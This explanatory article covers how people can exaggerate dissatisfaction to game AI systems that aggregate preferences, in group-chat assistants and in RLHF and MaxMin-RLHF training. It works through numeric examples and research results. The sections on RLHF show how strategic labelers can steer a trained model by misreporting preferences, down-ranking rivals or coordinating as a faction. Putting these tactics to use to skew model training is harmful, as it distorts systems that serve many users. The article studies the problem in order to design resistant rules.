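# Strategic exaggeration of dissatisfaction when AI systems aggregate many users' preferences

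## What does it mean to exaggerate dissatisfaction to an AI that serves many people?

An AI system that serves several people at once often has to make one choice for all of them, such as the time of a meeting or the tone a chatbot uses with millions of people. It relies largely on what people tell it to learn what each of them wants, which can tempt them to exaggerate. Someone who mildly dislikes an option can call it unbearable, and a system that treats the complaint as accurate may then drop an option that suited everyone else. Economists have long studied the same behaviour in voting, auctions and school admissions. AI systems extend it to settings where few people think of themselves as voting.

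### One meeting, two possible times

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe ask a shared assistant to schedule a weekly call at either 8 a.m. or 5 p.m. The assistant asks each of them to score both times from 0 (unbearable) to 10 (ideal). Chloe dislikes mornings but could tolerate 8 a.m., so her honest score for it is 4. Instead, she tells the assistant that 8 a.m. is unacceptable and gives it a 0.

| | 8 a.m. | 5 p.m. |
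|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 3 |
| Ben | 7 | 6 |
| Chloe (honest) | 4 | 8 |
| Average, Chloe honest | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Lowest score, Chloe honest | 4 | 3 |
| Average, Chloe reports 0 for 8 a.m. | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Lowest score, Chloe reports 0 for 8 a.m. | 0 | 3 |

The honest scores stand for utilities, which are numbers for how good an outcome is for a person, by their own preferences. A report is what the person tells the system about their preferences or satisfaction, true or not. Chloe's utility for 8 a.m. is 4, but she reports 0. Her report is an exaggeration because she overstates how much she dislikes the option in order to change the outcome.

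An aggregation rule turns everyone's reports into one decision. An averaging rule picks the option with the highest average reported utility, which is also the one with the highest total when the group is fixed. A worst-off rule, also called maximin, picks the option where the least satisfied person is best off. Both rules choose 8 a.m. if Chloe is honest and 5 p.m. if she reports 0 for 8 a.m. Her exaggeration raises her true utility from 4 to 8, but Ana's falls from 9 to 3 and Ben's from 7 to 6, so the group's true total falls from 20 to 17.

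The two rules can choose different times even when everyone reports honestly. If Ana had scored 5 p.m. at 5 instead of 3, averaging would still choose 8 a.m., by 20 points to 19, but the worst-off rule would choose 5 p.m., which nobody would have scored below 5. The rules also differ in how far Chloe must lower her score for 8 a.m. to get 5 p.m. chosen. With the numbers in the table, she has to go below 3 under the worst-off rule and below 1 under averaging.

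A rule is strategyproof if no one can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, let $f$ be the rule, $u_i$ the true utilities of person $i$, $r_i$ any other report that person could make, and $r_{-i}$ the reports of everyone else. The rule is strategyproof if

$$u_i(f(u_i, r_{-i})) \ge u_i(f(r_i, r_{-i}))$$

for every person and every possible set of reports. One counterexample is enough to sink a rule, and the table is a counterexample to both of these. A weaker standard, approximately strategyproof, allows a gain from misreporting as long as it never exceeds a small stated amount, usually written ε. Chloe gains 4 points on a 10-point scale, so neither rule meets the weaker standard for any ε below 4. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, carry both definitions over to the training of AI models.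 They compare expected gains there, since people's answers in training data are partly random. Designers can also attach payments, budgets or checks to a rule, and the whole package is then a mechanism.

### Where AI systems combine many people's preferences

The meeting is an example of the most visible setting, a shared assistant that decides for a group. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which also reports tests of 26 current models on tasks of this kind, describes the assistant's problem as choosing the action that maximises a weighted sum of the users' utilities, subject to constraints on who may overrule whom and who may see which information. With equal weights and no constraints, this is the averaging rule. But the paper's own meeting task relies on a constraint, because a time counts as a success only if it fits what every required attendee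 has said they can do. An attendee can therefore rule out a time they merely dislike by saying "I can't" instead of "I'd rather not", without needing to give it a low score.

Many assistants have no explicit rule for combining users' preferences. Instead, a language model reads everyone's messages and makes a proposal. Yang and colleagues suggest that such a model may favour assertive wording, because its training has given it no procedure for settling conflicts between users. If they are right, users can gain influence just by sounding more dissatisfied than they are, and there is no calculation for anyone to inspect.

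The largest chatbot companies have tried general-purpose group chats and then started to phase them out. OpenAI began a pilot in November 2025, and its *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) suggested using the feature to plan trips and choose a restaurant that suits everyone. From July 9, 2026, nobody could start or join a new group chat, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Microsoft (2025) launched Copilot Groups for up to 32 people, with Copilot proposing options and tallying votes, but began converting those chats into one-to-one conversations on August 18, 2026. OpenAI released a shared workspace, ChatGPT Space, in September 2026, but no single assistant has to arbitrate there because each collaborator works with their own ChatGPT, according to Keverenge's *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* (2026).

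Other products do put one assistant in front of a group. Wabi, which opened to the public in October 2026, helps the members of a group chat plan trips and other activities, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats*. Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered a beta version of Claude Tag, which places one Claude in a channel of the workplace chat service Slack. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) presents it as a teammate to whom anyone in the channel can hand tasks. In January, Google Workspace's *Better time suggestions for meeting with your colleagues using Gemini* (2026) announced that Gemini suggests meeting times based on colleagues' working hours and existing conflicts. In March, Google Workspace's *Use Help me schedule in Gmail to easily set up a meeting* (2026) announced that scheduling by email would work with several guests. When a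 tool reads calendars, people report their preferences through their calendars, and a colleague who merely dislikes mornings can block them out.

The closest match to the textbook problem is probably a restaurant concierge. Laguilles (2026) reports in *Zest launches AI restaurant concierge for group chats* that in November 2026 the company Zest launched one that people can add to a group chat, where it weighs their different tastes and returns options meant to suit them all. That description fits both an averaging rule and a worst-off rule, and a diner would need to know which one Zest uses to tell whether claiming to hate sushi would help.

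Most people who influence an AI system do so through training, rather than in a conversation they share with other users. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers have a language model write two answers to the same prompt and ask a labeler to pick the better one. They use many such picks to fit a reward model, a second program that scores answers. The usual fitting method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a labeler's chance of preferring one answer depends on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 1, the labeler picks the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time; with a gap of 3, about 95 percent. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

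When labelers disagree, a single reward model averages their preferences, even if nobody planned it. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives this from the fitting procedure. If group $u$ makes up a share $\eta(u)$ of the labelers and prefers answer A with probability $p_u$, the best-fitting reward model predicts that people prefer A with probability $\sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u$. If most labelers prefer A, a small minority who disagree lower this probability only slightly. In the paper's experiment on film-review text, most labelers preferred positive text and a minority preferred brevity. The trained model wrote very positive text and ignored brevity entirely.

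Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, groups labelers by the pattern of their answers and fits a separate reward model to each group. It then trains the language model to serve the worst-off group as well as possible. Priority goes to groups rather than individuals, so a lone unhappy labeler in a contented group gets none. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a less demanding way to combine preferences, lists unstable training and the burden of several reward models among MaxMin-RLHF's practical drawbacks.

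A labeler who can only pick A or B can still exaggerate by choosing more consistently than their real preference warrants. A labeler who slightly prefers formal answers will, if honest, sometimes pick the informal one, but they can feign a strong preference by picking the formal one every time. Kleine Buening and colleagues model misreporting this way, as a labeler who answers as if they had a different reward function. With a single reward model, the effect is limited because nobody can pick the formal answer more than 100 percent of the time. The limit is much looser when developers fit separate scores to each labeler and then combine them, since almost always picking the same kind of answer implies a very large gap between the options.

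The remaining setting is systems that keep learning from their users' ratings. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists ranking models built on users' rankings, approvals and clicks among the machine-learning systems that combine many people's preferences, often without their designers treating them as voting systems. Unlike hired labelers, who may never use the finished product, these raters are affected by the result. They can see what their last complaint achieved and adjust the next one. The problem arises only when one person's rating changes what other people get. If a thumbs-down changes only the rater's own feed, no preferences are aggregated and exaggeration doesn't harm anyone else.

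### Strong feelings, careless answers and sabotage

Chloe exaggerates if she reports a 0, because her utility is 4, but a nurse who gets home from a night shift at 7:30 would be truthful in reporting the same score. The assistant receives the same report from both, so if it guards against exaggeration by discounting every extreme score, it will do the most harm to the people with the most serious objections.

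Carelessness also produces false reports, but not on purpose. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists tired annotators and answers that shift with mood or framing separately from strategic annotation, in which people answer to get the result they want. If Ben types 7 and 6 without much thought, his errors are as likely to hurt him as to help him. Independent errors like these tend to cancel out across a large group, but exaggerations don't, because each one pushes towards what its author wants. Fatigue can push everyone in the same direction, as with the doctors in the chapter whose prescribing changes over the day, but it doesn't push them towards their own interests. Some people have no settled preference to report, which makes false reports harder to detect.

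Finally, a saboteur wants the system to fail. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their strategic labelers from the adversaries in other research, who corrupt some fraction of the training data. Under an averaging rule, Chloe would never give 5 p.m. a low score, since she wants it to win, but someone trying to ruin the call might give both times a 0, or give a high score to whichever one the others hate.

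These distinctions matter when choosing a remedy. A strategyproof rule removes Chloe's reason to lie, but the nurse still reports 0, as she should, and Ben is still careless. The saboteur doesn't change either, because he wasn't trying to get a better meeting time.

### Why the system cannot check a report against the truth

Chloe knows roughly how bad 8 a.m. would be for her, but the assistant has only her word and whatever it can observe of her behaviour. Zest relies on behaviour. Existing users can draw on up to two years of dining history, and its founder, Mario Gomez-Hall, told Laguilles, "We focus on where you've actually been." Card payments are harder to fake than opinions, but they don't measure utility. Stanford gives the example of a smart pantry that detects someone eating Doritos whenever there are Doritos and infers that the person prefers them, when habit and availability explain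 the choice just as well.

Even if everyone were honest, the assistant couldn't tell from the scores alone whether Chloe's 4 means the same as Ben's 4. Doubling all of Chloe's scores and subtracting 8 turns her 4 and 8 into 0 and 8. The new scores keep the options in the same order and the gaps between them in the same proportion, so they fit every choice she would make, including choices between gambles, as well as the old scores do. But they change the group's decision, just as her lie did. An honest person who uses 0 to mean "the worse of the two" therefore has the same effect on the decision as someone who writes 0 to get her way.

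One response is to rescale everyone's ratings so that each person's worst option gets 0 and best gets 10. Ana and Ben then each give 8 a.m. a 10 and the alternative a 0, Chloe does the reverse, and 8 a.m. wins by 20 to 10 however much Chloe says she would suffer. But with two options this is a majority vote, so 8 a.m. would win even if it meant that Chloe had to leave a small child alone in the house.

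A gentler correction uses each person's past ratings. According to Stanford, Community Notes, where users rate explanatory notes on social media posts, estimates how generous each rater is in general and separates that from the quality of the note. This method needs many ratings from each person, and it assumes that someone who always gives low ratings is a harsh rater, when the system may be serving them badly.

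Most people would agree, judging from the nurse's circumstances, that her objection to 8 a.m. outweighs a mild dislike of mornings. They can make that judgement without a score out of 10, but adding up dissatisfaction across people requires a more precise scale, which both meeting planners and training methods lack. In RLHF, adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gaps between scores. Preference comparisons therefore cannot show which of two groups is worse off. A method that protects the worst-off group has to set the zero point of each group's scale some other way, and that choice can determine which group it protects.

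## What does a user gain by exaggerating when the AI averages preferences?

Under an averaging rule, every report affects the result, so a user who can guess how the result will differ from what they want can gain by exaggerating. How this works depends on what the system averages. In the simpler case, the system averages the numbers people ask for, such as a temperature or a budget, and adopts that average. Other systems add up everyone's scores for each option and pick the option with the highest total.

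### One thermostat, five people

Suppose five people share an office, and an assistant sets the thermostat to the average of the temperatures they request, on a scale from 0 to 30 degrees. They want 18, 19, 21, 23 and 24 degrees, and each is happier the closer the room is to the temperature they want. If they all request what they want, the room is set to 21. The person who wants 24 can bring the room closer to that by requesting 30, which raises the average to 22.2. She would need to request 39 to get exactly 24, but the highest possible request is 30.

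The other four can exaggerate too, and once they start, the process ends with the reports in the last column.

| Wish | Honest report | Only the last person exaggerates | Everyone responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 19 | 19 | 19 | 5 |
| 21 | 21 | 21 | 30 |
| 23 | 23 | 23 | 30 |
| 24 | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| **Average** | **21** | **22.2** | **19** |

These final reports are an equilibrium because nobody can bring the room closer to the temperature they want by changing only their own report. The three people who want more than 19 degrees already request the maximum, and the one who wants 18 already requests 0. The person who wants 19 gets exactly that by requesting 5.

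The woman who started it ends up worse off than if everyone had been honest, since the room is now 5 degrees below her wish instead of 3. The group is also worse off, because the differences between the room temperature and the five wishes add up to 12 degrees instead of 10. The room gets colder because the scale leaves more space for exaggeration at the bottom. Someone who wants 18 can lower their request by 18 degrees, but someone who wants 24 can raise theirs by only 6. If the scale ran from 12 to 30, the equilibrium reports would be 12, 12, 21, 30 and 30, and the room would be back at 21. Whoever sets the ends of the scale therefore influences the result, even if nobody wants a temperature near them.

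The assistant also learns very little from the final reports. Three people ask for 30 degrees, and they would do so whether they wanted 20 or 29. If the assistant saved these requests as a record of what its users like, the record would be badly wrong.

### Why the exaggerations settle on a median

We can calculate the result of 19 without following anyone's strategy. It is the median of nine numbers, the five wishes and four fixed points at 6, 12, 18 and 24, which in order are: 6, 12, 18, 18, 19, 21, 23, 24, 24. The fixed points are the averages that would result if one, two, three or four of the five people requested 30 and the rest requested 0.

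Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, prove that this always works. They assume that each person has one favourite number and likes an outcome less the further it moves from that number in either direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, with $n$ people who count equally and favourites $b_1, \dots, b_n$, there is exactly one equilibrium outcome:

$$y^* = \text{median}\left(b_1, \dots, b_n, \tfrac{1}{n}, \tfrac{2}{n}, \dots, \tfrac{n-1}{n}\right)$$

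If some people count more than others, the fixed points become running totals of people's weights, starting with whoever wants the highest number.

To see why, suppose $k$ people want more than the equilibrium outcome $y^*$. They must all report 1, because anyone reporting less could gain by raising their report. Likewise, everyone who wants less than $y^*$ must report 0. Suppose also that one person wants exactly $y^*$ and reports whatever brings the average to $y^*$, as the person who wants 19 does. The $k$ people who want more contribute $k/n$ to the average, so $k$ of the fixed points lie at or below $y^*$ and the other $n-1-k$ lie at or above it. Adding the $k$ higher wishes gives $n-1$ numbers on the upper side. The same count gives $n-1$ on the lower side, so $y^*$ is in the middle. A similar argument covers the case where the outcome is nobody's favourite. In Renault and Trannoy's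 own example, four people who want 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 end up at 0.5.

Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, note that in this equilibrium no group can change its reports together in a way that benefits every member, so organising doesn't help the users who lose out. They also point out that with equal weights the formula has the same form as a known family of strategyproof rules. Averaging the exaggerated reports then gives the same result as taking a suitable median of honest ones, which is one reason to consider medians as a remedy.

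In a large group, the equilibrium has an even simpler description. If $F(y)$ is the share of people whose favourite is $y$ or lower, then

$$y^* = 1 - F(y^*)$$

so the outcome equals the share of people who want more than it. From this, Renault and Trannoy derive limits on how far exaggeration can move the result. If the average wish is $\mu$, the outcome lies between $1-\sqrt{1-\mu}$ and $\sqrt{\mu}$. The gap can be widest when the average wish lies a quarter of the way from either end of the scale, where it can reach 0.25, or 7.5 degrees on the thermostat. If half the people want 0 and half want 0.5, for example, the average wish is 0.25, but those who want 0.5 all report 1 and get exactly what they want. When the average wish is in the middle of the scale, the gap is at most about 0.21.

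As the group grows, each person's influence shrinks, but the distortion they can cause together does not. With 1,000 users, nobody can move the average by more than 0.03 degrees, yet if they all exaggerate, the room can still end up 7.5 degrees from the average of what they actually want. Many people may not bother to lie for such a small gain, but in theory they will if lying has no downside for them.

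### Running down the option that is about to win

When the system chooses between separate options, a user can gain by exaggerating the faults of the likely winner. Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate this with two labelers and two possible behaviours for a trained model, X and Y. Each labeler's utility is a weighted sum of a behaviour's two features. Suppose these are how thorough and how friendly the model's answers are. X scores 1/2 on both, while Y scores 3/4 for thoroughness and 0 for friendliness. Labeler 1 cares only about thoroughness, so their true weights are (1, 0). Labeler 2 cares only about friendliness, so theirs are (0, 1).

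| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, honest | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2, honest | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total, both honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 1, reporting weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total after that report | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Labeler 1 has nothing against friendliness, but claims to dislike it as much as they like thoroughness. This reduces labeler 1's reported value for X to zero, so Y wins. Labeler 1's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to 0, and the true total falls from 1 to 3/4. A milder lie would also have worked, since any claimed weight on friendliness below −1/2 is enough. Labeler 1 scores Y honestly in both cases.

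The example uses Pessimistic Social Welfare, a training method meant to maximise the labelers' total utility. It assumes there is already enough data to learn each labeler's reported weights exactly, so more data wouldn't correct the false ones.

A quarter of the total utility is lost in this case, but a single liar can eliminate nearly all of it. For example, ten people score two options from 0 to 10. Nine of them get a utility of 1 from the first option and nothing from the second. The tenth gets nothing from the first and 0.01 from the second. If everyone is honest, the first option wins by 9 to 0.01. If the tenth person reports 10 for the second option, it wins by 10 to 9, and the true total falls from 9 to 0.01 while the liar gains only 0.01.

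Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a general version of this in Proposition 3.4. Let $B$ be the maximum length of a labeler's weight vector, and $L$ the maximum length of an option's feature vector. In their worst case, the best option has a total value close to $BL$, while the option the method picks has a total value of only $\varepsilon$, which can be arbitrarily small. The lying labeler causes this by claiming to care strongly about a third feature, which nobody values but the bad option has a lot of.

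Both versions depend on everyone else having mild preferences. If each of the nine people got 10 points from the first option instead of 1, that option would have 90 points, and the tenth person could not change the outcome. Exaggeration is most dangerous when most people care a little and one person can claim to care a great deal. That seems plausible for a chatbot's tone, which few users feel strongly about.

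### Lies that carry no risk

If the woman who wants 24 degrees requests 30, she risks leaving the room further from 24 than an honest request would, which happens when the other four requests average more than 23.25. Some lies carry no such risk when the system adds up scores instead of averaging requests.

Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, call a misreport safe if it never leaves a person worse off than honesty would, whatever the others report. They study the division of goods, where maximising the sum of utilities means giving each item to whoever reports the highest value for it. Reporting the maximum for every item is a safe lie. The liar gains whenever the highest competing report for an item falls between their true value and the maximum, and is otherwise no worse off, because the items are free.

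In a single shared decision, a user can safely exaggerate by giving their favourite option the top score and their least favourite the bottom score. Raising the favourite's score can change the result only by making the favourite win, and lowering the least favourite's score can change it only by making that option lose. Giving every option the maximum would achieve nothing, since all the totals would rise together. Chloe, who wanted the 5 p.m. call, can therefore report 10 for 5 p.m. and 0 for 8 a.m. without knowing Ana's or Ben's preferences.

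Exaggerating is risky only when there is a third option that the user ranks between the other two. If Chloe also gives 0 to a tolerable compromise, she improves her favourite's chances of beating it, but she may also cause the time she likes least to win.

### What caps and common scales can fix

A scale with a top and a bottom limits how far one person can move the average by exaggerating, and a narrower scale limits it further. If the thermostat accepts only requests between 18 and 24 degrees, one of the five people can move the average by at most 1.2 degrees, compared with 6 on the full scale. Renault and Trannoy describe how Spain and Italy let taxpayers direct part of their income tax to the church but cap the share, which stops a determined minority from pulling the total too far. But a cap also rules out some outcomes even when everyone wants them. If all five people want the room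 at 16 degrees, they can't have it when the thermostat accepts nothing below 18.

But a cap doesn't remove the reason to lie. People who wanted more than the average would still request 24, and Proposition 3.4 holds even though $B$ limits how strong a preference anyone can report. A cap also doesn't help honest people who use only the middle of the scale, since scores of 6 and 4 have a fifth of the influence of scores of 10 and 0.

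Normalising the reports goes further by making everyone use the same amount of the scale. In the version that Hartman and colleagues analyse, each person's reported values must add up to the same total, so claiming more for one item means claiming less for another. With at least three items, someone who knows nothing about the others' reports has no safe lie. But knowing one other person's report can be enough to make a lie safe again. Suppose a user knows that a rival places no value on one item but will narrowly outbid them on everything else. The user can't win those other items, so they lose nothing by putting all their points on the one the rival doesn't want.

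For a shared decision, the equivalent is to rescale everyone's scores to run from 0 to 10, which leaves nothing to exaggerate when there are only two options. With three, people can still exaggerate the score in the middle. Suppose noon is now a possible time for the weekly call, and the three colleagues have these rescaled scores:

| | 8 a.m. | Noon | 5 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
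| Ben | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Chloe, honest | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Total, Chloe honest | 10 | 23 | 18 |
| Total, Chloe reports 0 for noon | 10 | 16 | 18 |

Noon suits everyone reasonably well and wins easily if Chloe is honest. If she claims that noon is as bad as 8 a.m., the call moves to 5 p.m., Ana's worst time. Chloe can do this safely only if she roughly knows the other scores, because in a group with more early risers the same lie could move the call to 8 a.m. Without rescaling, she could lie safely without knowing anything about the other scores. Rescaling is therefore a real improvement in a large anonymous group, but a small one among colleagues who know each other's habits.

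### Why standard RLHF rewards ranking a rival too low

Labelers can also exploit standard RLHF, even though they only choose between pairs of answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with the result that RLHF, without the penalty for drifting from the original model, picks the winner of a Borda count. In a Borda count, every voter ranks all the options, and an option earns one point for each option a voter places below it.

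The link comes from the way developers fit the reward model. Suppose labelers compare every pair of answers equally often, and let $P(y \succ y')$ be the share who prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$. The Bradley–Terry scores $s$ that fit these choices best satisfy, for every answer $y$,

$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_y - s_{y'})}} = \sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $y$ against all the other answers, and the right side is the number $y$ actually gets, both expressed as shares of the labelers. An answer that wins more often must therefore have a higher score. Wins are the same as Borda points, because a labeler who ranks an answer above three others will choose it in three comparisons.

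An answer's score thus depends partly on how it does against answers that can't win. A labeler who wants to defeat a strong rival can exploit this by choosing those answers over it. *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?* (Kube and Puppe, 2008) uses an example with three voters and four options, where each voter gives 4 points to their first choice and 1 to their last. Compared with a scale from 3 to 0, this gives every option one more point per voter and leaves the winner unchanged.

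| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1, honest | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Total, all honest | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Voter 1, exaggerating | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total after that report | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Option b wins if all three voters are honest. Voter 1 prefers a, and can make it win by ranking b last instead of second and moving d, which all three voters like least, up to second. If voter 1 were a labeler comparing pairs of answers, they would lie by choosing c and d over b, and d over c. They would still answer truthfully when comparing a with any other option, including b, so a developer who checked only the comparisons involving the labeler's favourite would find nothing wrong.

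As Kim and colleagues point out, a model trained without the drift penalty will always give the answer with more support, even if the margin is tiny. A few dishonest labelers can therefore change the model's behaviour completely when two answers are nearly tied. The penalty that developers normally apply softens this jump, since the model moves only part of the way towards the winning answer.

### What people do when they can exaggerate

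French firms have to pay a training tax, but they can choose which schools and training programmes receive it. The overall allocation is an average of their choices, weighted by how much tax each firm pays. According to Renault and Trannoy, firms, especially small ones, typically give all of their money to one institution, which fits the prediction that people report extremes. But firms might also choose a single institution to avoid extra paperwork.

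Experiments can separate these explanations because researchers assign each participant a preferred result and pay them according to how close the actual result comes to it. In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) had participants vote on the quantity of a public good, which was set at the average of their votes. According to Renault and Trannoy's summary, participants misreported their preferences only moderately, and the results fell between the honest average and the strategic prediction.

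*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports an experiment on a harder problem, in which groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects. The 120 participants, recruited in Karlsruhe, formed 24 groups. Half of the groups used the average of their members' proposals. The other half took the median proposal for each project and scaled the results to add up to 100. Each group made 24 decisions. Members knew only their own ideal split in 15 of them and everyone's in the other 9. Under averaging, a participant whose ideal was 10, 8 and 82 had good reason to propose 0, 0 and 100.

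None of the 288 decisions under averaging matched the average of the members' true ideals. Only 8 matched the main predicted equilibrium, although one member's mistake is enough to prevent an exact match. Participants tended to propose extremes when the best strategy was easy to see, but did so less often when it was hard to work out. With three projects, the average can differ from someone's ideal on several projects at once, and it isn't obvious which one to exaggerate.

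The median groups also earned more in total. They reached the best possible split in 13 percent of their decisions, and the averaging groups never did. That comparison is a little unfair as a test of honesty, because averaging honest proposals would also have missed the best split for all four sets of ideals in the experiment.

Kube and Puppe tested the Borda example with 144 people in Bonn. In each committee of three, one member knew the other two's preferences and could get their favourite by ranking the rival last. When all three voted at the same time, only 11 percent of the informed members did this under one set of payoffs and 17 percent under another. When the informed member could see the other votes first, about half of those who could gain by lying did.

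Risk probably explains the difference. The lie would raise the informed member's payoff from 9 to 14 if the others voted honestly, but it could reduce it to 3 or 0 if they didn't. Nearly half of the informed members in the simultaneous votes instead played it safe by ranking their second choice first, to make sure that nothing worse won. Kube and Puppe regard the 50 percent figure as an upper limit for real elections, where the best lie is harder to find. An assistant that collects preferences in an open group chat is closer to their easy case, because the last person to answer has seen everyone else's reports. Asking each person privately would remove that advantage.

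## What does a user gain by complaining when the AI favours the worst-off?

A worst-off rule ranks each option by the lowest score any user gives it, so one low score can defeat an option that everyone else likes. A user who wants a different outcome gains by giving the likely winner a falsely low score. The effect of that score doesn't shrink as the group grows. In large groups, worst-off rules are therefore much easier to exploit than averaging rules.

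### Two restaurants, three friends

Suppose A, B and C each score two restaurants, X and Y, from 0 to 10 and ask an assistant to choose between them. A much prefers Y, while B and C prefer X.

| | Scores for X (A, B, C) | Lowest | Scores for Y (A, B, C) | Lowest | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 9, 4, 5 | 4 | X |
| A claims X is worth 1 | 1, 6, 7 | 1 | 9, 4, 5 | 4 | Y |
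| B answers that Y is worth 0 | 1, 6, 7 | 1 | 9, 0, 5 | 0 | X |
| A lowers X to 0 | 0, 6, 7 | 0 | 9, 0, 5 | 0 | Tie |

A's first complaint raises A's utility from 6 to 9. Any score for X below 4 would have worked, because Y's lowest score is 4. B would get only 4 from Y, so B scores Y at 0 and X wins again. A then lowers X's score to 0 too.

The exaggeration stops there because the scale has no lower number. If the assistant tosses a coin to break the tie, A can expect 7.5 points, B 5 and C 6, compared with 6, 6 and 7 when everyone was honest. Nobody can do better by changing only their own report. The reports now show that each restaurant has at least one opponent, but not how strongly anyone objects.

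Designers can break such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest and so on, a refinement called leximin. If all three friends exaggerate as much as they can, A gives X a 0, and B and C both give Y a 0. X wins because fewer people gave it a 0. With two options and this much exaggeration, leximin picks whichever option the majority prefers, as averaging the scores would, so a designer who chose the worst-off rule to protect minorities loses that protection.

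### Why one complaint is enough

A had no reason to raise Y's score from 9 to 10, and the same is true of anyone who prefers the losing option. They score the loser higher than the winner, and therefore higher than the winner's lowest score. The winner's lowest score is at least as high as the loser's, so the loser's lowest score must have come from someone else, and raising their own score won't change it.

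Complaints are far more powerful when the AI favours the worst-off. With two options, any user who prefers the losing one can single-handedly make it win by rating the other 0, as long as nobody has rated the losing one 0.

When 100 people score options from 0 to 10, one person's report can change an option's average by at most 0.1 points, but it can lower the option's score under a worst-off rule from 10 to 0. Suppose 99 people give X a 9 and Y a 5, and the hundredth person's honest scores are 7 for X and 8 for Y. Both rules choose X. If the hundredth person instead gives X a 0, X's average falls only from 8.98 to 8.91, and X still wins under averaging. Under the worst-off rule, Y now wins because its lowest score is 5 and X's is 0. The hundredth person gains 1 point by lying and the others lose 4 points each, so the group's true total falls from 898 to 503.

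A careless answer has the same effect as a deliberate exaggeration. If each of 100 people has a 1 percent chance of giving an option a 0 by mistake, the option has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one 0. A large system therefore can't apply a worst-off rule directly to individual scores, even if everyone is honest.

### The same lie in model training

MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model to serve the worst-off group of labelers, is also vulnerable to this kind of lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with the same two behaviours as in their averaging example: a balanced model that scores 1/2 for thoroughness and 1/2 for friendliness, and a thorough model that scores 3/4 for thoroughness and 0 for friendliness. Labeler 1 cares only about thoroughness, with true weights (1, 0). Labeler 2 now cares equally about both, with true weights (1/2, 1/2).

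| | Balanced model | Thorough model |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, honest | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2, honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Lower of the two | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Labeler 1, reporting weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Lower of the two after that report | 0 | 3/8 |

If both labelers are honest, the method picks the balanced model. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike friendliness, the balanced model seems to leave labeler 1 with nothing, so the method picks the thorough one. Labeler 1's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to 3/8. Any claimed weight on friendliness below −1/4 would have been enough to change the choice.

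The true total rises from 1 to 9/8, and an averaging rule would have picked the thorough model even if everyone had reported honestly. But the developers chose a worst-off rule to protect whoever would do badly under averaging, and one false report removes that protection.

As in the averaging example, the proof assumes that the developers learn the reported weights exactly. It also leaves out the penalty for drifting from the original model and treats each labeler as a separate group.

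### Does it help to protect groups instead of individuals?

In practice, MaxMin-RLHF pools many labelers in each group, which reduces the influence of a single liar. Suppose labeler 1 is one of 20 people who care only about thoroughness, and the method gives their group the average of their reported weights. If one of them reports (1, −1), the group's weight on friendliness falls only to −1/20. It has to fall below −1/4 to change the result, so at least six of the 20 would have to report (1, −1).

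A single member therefore gains nothing by exaggerating alone. But all 20 want the same result, so they share an interest in coordinating their exaggeration. Grouping people by their preferences puts together those who would benefit from each other's exaggerations.

A small faction might also try to get a group of its own. Chakraborty and colleagues form the groups with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between matching labelers to the reward model that best fits their answers and refitting the models. The training objective, as *MPO* describes it, doesn't weight the groups by size. If a few labelers agreed on an unusual pattern of answers and the procedure gave them their own reward model, they would get as much protection as a group of thousands. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that research on these methods has generally assumed honest feedback.

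Using fewer, larger groups makes both tactics harder, but it also hides more of the people the rule is supposed to protect, because each group's reward model averages its members' preferences.

### Playing down what one is about to receive

Rules that favour the worst-off can also divide things among people, and here too the way to gain by lying is to understate the value of one's own share. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (Psomas and Verma, 2022) uses normalised values to study rules that allocate indivisible items so that the least satisfied person is as satisfied as possible.

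A rule is obviously manipulable if some lie improves either the worst or the best result a person could get, considering everything the others might report. People can find such a lie without knowing anything about the others' preferences.

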